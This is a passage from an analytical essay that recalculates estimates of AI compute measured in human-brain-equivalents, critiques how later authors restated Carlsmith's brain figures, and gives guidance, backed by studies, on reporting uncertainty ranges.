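Sharma also argues that, if efficiency did not improve, training runs growing at the historical rate would exceed any reasonable energy budget by the mid-2030s. This claim holds up well. Growth of 3.5-fold a year leads to a run of 2.4e31 FLOP in 2035. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, that run would use 2.4e19 joules, about 16 times the electricity that all data centres used in 2024. In the tenfold scenario, a single run would use nearly 500 times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. The calculation doesn't involve C_brain, so uncertainty about the brain doesn't weaken it.

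### Which claims survive

| Claim in the paper | Recalculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Type I has about 500 times Earth's capacity | 1e16 ÷ 2e13 = 500 | Holds at equal share and efficiency |
| Type II has an enormous surplus per person | At least 15 million per person at a 1% share | Holds |
| Training runs outgrow energy budgets without better efficiency | 16 times the data-centre electricity of 2024 for one run | Holds if growth continues |
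| The brain is more efficient than AI hardware | Reverses if C_brain is below 2e13 | Likely, but by an unknown factor |
| Type I at 1% matches the population | Exactly 1.0 per person | Undecided |
| Earth supplies tens of millions of brain-equivalents | 18,000 to 11 million in 2024 | Fails |
| Type I has a surplus of many orders of magnitude per person | 100 per person with all its power | Fails |
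| Earth at full allocation exceeds Type I at 1% | 2e25 against 1e26 FLOP/s | Fails |
| A 1.2-gigawatt site uses ten times the energy of 100 training runs in a year | About 126 runs | Fails |

The conclusion about Type II holds even with every unfavourable value in the paper applied at once. The central result at a 1% share is 38 billion brain-equivalents per person. An AI share of 5% and a PUE of 1.3 reduce this to about 1.5 billion, and a C_brain of 1e18 reduces it further to 15 million. A Type I civilisation has no such margin, since a 1% share with the same unfavourable values would supply one brain-equivalent for every 2,600 people.

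## How to report the result

People often quote an estimate without its conditions, which can change the result. For example, two later works restated Carlsmith's figures for the brain in ways that give very different numbers of brain-equivalents.

### How later authors restated Carlsmith

Carlsmith wrote that estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for matching the human brain "seem plausible to me". He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required below 10%.

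Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They write that Carlsmith's four methods "converge on a broad range" of 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s "occurring in the human brain". But the lower end is the middle of the range Carlsmith found plausible, and the upper end is the value he thought the compute needed to match the brain's task performance was unlikely to exceed. "Converge" is also too strong, because Carlsmith used one method only to set an upper bound and had not vetted another.

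The quantity being estimated has also changed. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to match the brain's performance, and he stressed that this estimate does not assume the brain performs anything like floating-point operations.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then argue for 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They add about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones, and about two more because neurons also compute when they don't fire. Correcting the quotation doesn't refute these arguments. But their result is three to four orders of magnitude above the highest value Carlsmith called plausible. They describe it as near the top of his range, so a reader would think the two works roughly agree.

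The brain figure has a large effect on their forecast. They assume an H100 delivers about 1e15 FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour, so a system needing 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. A system needing 1e15 FLOP/s would cost $2.50 an hour, well below their target of $25. The cost equals the target at 1e16 FLOP/s, which is inside the range Carlsmith found plausible.

Shiller stays closer to the original, taking 1e15 FLOP/s as Carlsmith's "preferred estimate" for reproducing brain-like competence in a brain-like way. This fairly describes Carlsmith's median for one type of brain model but leaves out his range. Shiller's table of results for the human-brain benchmark covers five hardware scenarios and varies the share of computing power for digital minds from 0.001% to 10%, but keeps the brain at 1e15. One entry for 2030 is 61,600 digital minds. Carlsmith's range would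 put this anywhere from 616 to 6.16 million. Shiller also tries other benchmarks, such as language models and the part of the brain involved in thinking, but none is above 1e15.

The table shows what each version would mean for the running example, with the hardware at its central values.

| Version | FLOP/s | Stated probability | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, plausible estimates | 1e13 to 1e17 | None | 70,000 to 700 million |
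| Carlsmith, enough for a match | 1e15 | More than 50% | At least 7 million |
| Carlsmith, required for a match | More than 1e21 | Less than 10% | Fewer than 7 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, restating Carlsmith | 1e15 to 1e21 | None | 7 to 7 million |
| Shiller, restating Carlsmith | 1e15 | None | 7 million |
| Running example | 1e13 to 1e17 | 90%, assumed | 70,000 to 700 million |

The running example also changes Carlsmith's result, because it treats his plausible range as a 90% range. Anyone who credited that probability to Carlsmith would introduce a new error. A report should therefore separate what a source states from what the estimator has added.

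### What a report should contain

| Part | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Definition, date and formula | To know what the number counts and to recalculate it |
| Table of inputs, with central value, range, probability, source and kind of uncertainty | To replace an input and to see which values are assumptions |
| Method of combination and assumed dependence | The same ranges give a half-width of 2.03 OOM in quadrature and 2.45 OOM when multiplied at their extremes |
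| Median with a stated interval | A "central" value could otherwise be the mode (2,000) or the mean (400 million) |
| Shares of variance and their scale | To see which input to dispute or study |
| Break-even values | To draw a conclusion without accepting the estimator's distribution |
| What the estimate leaves out | To avoid reading computing capacity as a number of separate brains |
| Spreadsheet or code | To find errors that the text doesn't show |

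Official guidance supports most of this list. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires an uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) first requires assessors to define a quantity so that someone could, at least in principle, determine its true value.

"The FLOP/s that are enough to match a brain" fails this test, because if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, so is 1e16. The estimator has to specify either the smallest sufficient rate or the rate that a certain kind of brain model needs. The two rates can differ widely, since the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's.

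For the inputs, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's manual for analysts, recommends an assumptions log. The log describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why. An entry for utilisation could read "0.1 to 0.5, assumed; changes the result from 3.2 million to 16 million; low reliability, because no average for the world's chips was available", followed by the name and date.

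*The AQuA Book* also suggests giving a date after which analysts should refresh or review their data. This is useful for chip counts. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains 0.1 OOM in about three months, which equals the half-width of the chip count's range in the running example.

Some sources of uncertainty are too poorly understood to include in the range. For each of these, Benford and colleagues ask assessors to describe:

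- where it enters the assessment and what causes it
- how it affects the result, but not how much
- why it is difficult to quantify
- what the assessment assumes about it
- what could reduce it or make it easier to quantify

They also tell assessors not to call such an uncertainty "minor" or "unlikely" to matter. An assessor who can judge that much can make at least a rough probability judgement, and should include the uncertainty in the range.

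By this rule, the report in the running example should state how many separate brains the chips' memory would hold, rather than give a general warning about memory, because the estimator can calculate that number. The availability of suitable software is harder to quantify, but the report should still tell the reader that the estimate assumes such software exists.

The spreadsheet is useful even when the text seems complete. Shiller's text divides the human figure by 1,000 to get 1e12 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, but the table of benchmarks gives 7e13. A reader with the formulas could see which value the calculations use. *The AQuA Book* also requires someone other than the analyst to check the work, which is much easier with the spreadsheet than with a page of results.

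### A model report of the running example

| Input | Central value | Range, treated as 90% | Source | Kind of uncertainty | Share of variance (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.6e7 | 1.3e7 to 2.0e7 | Epoch AI | Incomplete data on installation delays | 0.2% |
| Peak 8-bit rate (FLOP/s per chip) | 2e15 | Fixed | Epoch AI | None, set by definition | 0% |
| Utilisation | 0.22 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Assumption | Measurable, but no world average available | 3% |
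| C_brain (FLOP/s) | 1e15 | 1e13 to 1e17 | Carlsmith; 90% is an assumption | Limited knowledge and choice of brain model | 97% |

> The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could supply about 7 million brain-equivalents (median; 90% range 70,000 to 800 million). One brain-equivalent (C_brain) is the computing rate needed to model a human brain in just enough detail to reproduce its task performance. The formula is chips × peak rate × utilisation ÷ C_brain. The inputs are assumed to be independent and lognormal, so their uncertainties on a logarithmic scale combine in quadrature. C_brain accounts for 97% of the variance on that scale. With the hardware inputs at their central values, the count exceeds the human population (8.2 billion) only if C_brain is below about 9e11 FLOP/s. The count covers only arithmetic; at 1e14 bytes per brain, the chips' memory would hold about 13,000 separate brains.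 The count also assumes that suitable software is available, and the range does not include uncertainty about this. The attached spreadsheet contains every formula.

The paragraph gives the break-even value for the human population because many readers will make that comparison. A report for a different purpose should use the threshold relevant to that purpose.

### Significant figures, probabilities, axes and "irreducible"

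One significant figure is enough for the result. The difference between 7 million and 8 million is 0.06 OOM, while the half-width of the uncertainty range is about 2 OOM. Shiller prints three figures, as in 6.16e04. This helps a reader trace the calculation but suggests far more precision than the inputs allow. The extra digits belong in the spreadsheet, where they stop rounding errors from building up.

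Even a rough estimate may need more digits near a threshold. The break-even C_brain for the human population is 8.6e11 FLOP/s. Rounding it to 1e12 would make the lowest estimate in AI Impacts' survey seem to reach parity exactly, although that estimate gives only 7 billion brain-equivalents for 8.2 billion people.

**"Plus or minus 1 OOM"** can describe very different ranges if no probability is given. If the true value has a 50% chance of lying within 1 OOM of the estimate, the 90% range is plus or minus 2.4 OOM. Sharma's paper gives two different bands for the same tables, and a stated probability would have made the mismatch easier to notice.

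Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do better, giving an 80% chance that the computing needs of human-level AI are within 4 OOM of the brain's. Assuming a lognormal distribution, a reader can convert this into a 90% range of ±5.1 OOM.

Words such as "likely" need the same care. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Carlsmith calls a probability below 10% "unlikely", which the IPCC would call "very unlikely", but his meaning is clear because he also gives the number.

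A chart of the result needs a logarithmic axis, for the same reason a tornado chart does. The tick labels should be ordinary numbers, such as "1 million", because many readers will mistake "6" on an axis labelled "log₁₀" for a count of six.

A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so it doesn't suit a forecast in which some draws contain no digital minds. If a report uses one anyway, the probability of zero needs its own bar or a sentence in the caption. Probabilities and shares of variance belong on a linear axis, because readers need to compare their sizes directly.

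**"Irreducible"** should mean that no further study could reduce the uncertainty. Psychologists who study how people react to uncertain figures distinguish unknown facts that somebody could find out from future events that depend on chance. All the inputs of the running example describe the end of 2025 or the human brain, so none depends on a future event. Data-centre operators could measure utilisation, and experiments could show how much detail a model of a synapse needs.

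Experiments can't determine which definition of "match" to use, but the estimator settles that by choosing one. Calling the uncertainty in C_brain irreducible would discourage research on the input that matters most. Describing it as "unlikely to shrink much within a few years" is more accurate, if the estimator has reasons to think so.

### Whether a range costs trust

An estimator may worry that a range as wide as 70,000 to 800 million will make readers dismiss the estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on how people react to ranges.

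In one online experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

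The effects below are pooled over the four online experiments and measured in d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Added to the single figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The verbal statement reduced trust several times as much, although it contained less information. One of these experiments was preregistered and used a national sample and figures on migration, a contested topic in Britain. Participants with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less in general, but the range affected them no differently from the others.

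The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 answered questions about it. The version with a range (3.9%, between 3.7% and 4.1%) made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19), but did not significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Another experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty with a plain figure. A range without a central value significantly reduced trust in the number (d of about 0.35), but a range next to a central value did not. The "plus or minus" format also reduced trust in this experiment, but not significantly in the migration experiment. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem any more uncertain. These results support giving a median followed by the two ends of its range, the format Epoch AI uses for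 chip sales.

These studies are weaker evidence about estimates in brain-equivalents because they tested narrower ranges. The range for unemployment extended only about 5% either way, and the range in the format experiment, from 17,000 to 215,000, spanned 1.1 orders of magnitude, while the running example's range spans four. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) thought it unclear whether earlier findings would hold even for Covid-19 statistics, so they ran a new international experiment with 10,519 people. Ranges of several orders of magnitude need their own test for the same reason.

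Readers may also overlook how wide such a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, participants did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. The researchers suggest that people may not know whether a range is wide without further context. An estimator can give that context by saying that the upper end is more than 10,000 times the lower end.

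Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because a figure with a range of four orders of magnitude is less informative than an employment statistic. Trust in the source matters more to an estimator, and numerical ranges hardly affected it. Omitting the range is also risky. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may react badly if they later feel misled by uncertain numbers presented as absolutes.

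### When a full report is too much

Official guidance largely supports the objection that a back-of-the-envelope calculation doesn't need eight parts and a spreadsheet. *The AQuA Book* says that nobody needs to spend months checking a simple analysis with little influence on a decision, although it requires some documentation even if the analyst is the only user. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* allows less detail when an assessment is urgent.

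A long report can also mislead. A table showing that C_brain accounts for 97% of the variance looks like a measurement, but that share depends on the estimator's ranges and the probabilities assumed for them. Labelling the assumptions helps, but some readers will skip the labels and remember the percentage. For a passing remark in an article, a shorter account may be more honest because it doesn't make the estimate look more precise than it is.

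The full version is worth the effort if other people will reuse the number, if a costly decision depends on it, or if the conclusion changes within the range. Most of the work is already done by then, since the estimator needs the ranges and the formula to calculate the result. In other cases, three sentences are enough:

> The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could supply about 7 million brain-equivalents, with a 90% range of 70,000 to 800 million. The central estimate is the chips' sustained computing rate, about 7e21 FLOP/s, divided by the 1e15 FLOP/s assumed to match one human brain. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the brain figure, which could plausibly be a hundred times higher or lower. The estimate does not account for memory limits.

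If the result is reported with its assumption of 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, a reader who prefers 1e16 can divide the count by ten without looking anything up. The shorter wording "an estimated 7 million brain-equivalents" would not allow that correction because it omits the assumption.
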